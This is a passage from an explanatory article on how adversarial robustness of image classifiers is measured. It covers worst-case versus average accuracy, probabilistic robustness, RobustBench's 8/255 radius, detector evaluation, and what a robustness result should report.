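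Average accuracy across attacks can hide large weaknesses. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt network had 47.9% accuracy against the wood grain attack but 2.5% against the polygon attack, so an attacker who can choose between the two will use polygons.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) reports both average robustness across attacks and robustness to the worst case. It tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including norm-bounded noise, warps and colour changes. Average robustness had improved over time, but when the attacker could pick the worst attack for each image, every model did worse than random guessing. At the top strengths, part of that failure may come from images changed so much that they no longer belong to their original class, so checking that the labels still apply is even more important for the worst case than for the average.

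None of these calibrated strengths measures how likely an attack is. Simulated snow strong enough to reduce an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 25% may be heavier or lighter than real snowfall. A researcher would have to compare the simulated images with photographs taken in snow to find out.

### Tolerating rare failures inside the ball

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if a single perturbation in the ball fools the model, however hard it is to find. Robey and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement in 2022, called probabilistic robustness. The model must be right for all but a small share ρ of perturbations, drawn at random from a chosen distribution over the ball:

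$$P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big) \ge 1-\rho$$

With ρ = 0.01, a model is allowed to fail on one random perturbation in a hundred. As ρ approaches zero, the requirement approaches worst-case robustness, so researchers can adjust ρ as well as the radius.

For images, resisting worst-case perturbations is a much stronger requirement than resisting random ones of the same radius. Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 whose 3,072 weights all have the same magnitude, and let one unit be the change in its score when one input value moves by the full radius ε. An attacker can move every value in the harmful direction and shift the score by 3,072 units. If each value instead changes by an independent, uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel, and the total shift has a standard deviation of √(3,072/3) = 32 units.

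If an image is 300 units from the boundary and the radius is 8/255, an attacker can cross the boundary using about a tenth of the budget, or 0.8/255. For a random perturbation at the full 8/255 to cross the boundary, it would have to land more than nine standard deviations from its average, which practically never happens. The classifier therefore has almost perfect probabilistic robustness on this image but hardly any adversarial robustness.

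Probabilistic robustness suits a budget meant to represent camera noise or other accidents, provided that the sampling distribution resembles them. It is also easy to test, since about 300 random perturbations without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But random testing cannot rule out very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. A small ρ offers no protection against an attacker who searches for failures.

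### RobustBench and its single radius

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models against ℓ∞ attacks only at 8/255. With 10,000 test images, a score like the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024 has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Some attacked images no longer show their original class at this radius, so a one-point lead at the top of the ranking may come from images that no longer have a correct label. Checking whether the leading model is still ahead at 2/255 and 4/255, where far fewer labels are in doubt, would be more informative.

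Lorenz and colleagues objected in 2021 that simple detectors catch almost every image attacked at 8/255. Researchers could also account for this by counting an attack as successful only if the model errs and the detector misses the attack. Accuracy might then be lowest at some middle radius, because small perturbations fool fewer models and large ones are easier to detect. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors. By the standards of Carlini and colleagues, testing a detector shows little unless the test includes an attack designed to fool both the detector and the classifier. Such an attack could succeed at 8/255 even though detectors catch AutoAttack's images.

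Researchers can keep 8/255 as one marked point on a longer curve, so that readers can still compare new models with older ones.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a robustness result or compare it with another:

- **Purpose:** whether the budget represents an attacker, accidental changes or a comparison with human vision, and what the attacker knows and can do.
- **Measure:** the norm or other distance, with any extra caps. For a learned distance such as LPIPS, this includes the network and its version.
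- **Pixel scale:** whether values run from 0 to 1 or 0 to 255, and whether the limit applies before or after the model rescales its input.
- **Resolution:** the size of the image at the point where the attacker changes it, as well as the size the model receives.
- **Radii:** the range tested, the reason for its upper end, and the training radius if it differs.
- **Evidence that labels are preserved:** how many people looked at attacked images, at which radii, which attacks produced the images, and how often the viewers still named the original class.
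- **The curve:** accuracy from the clean images up to the radius where it reaches zero, with the attacks, their numbers of steps and restarts, and the number of test images.
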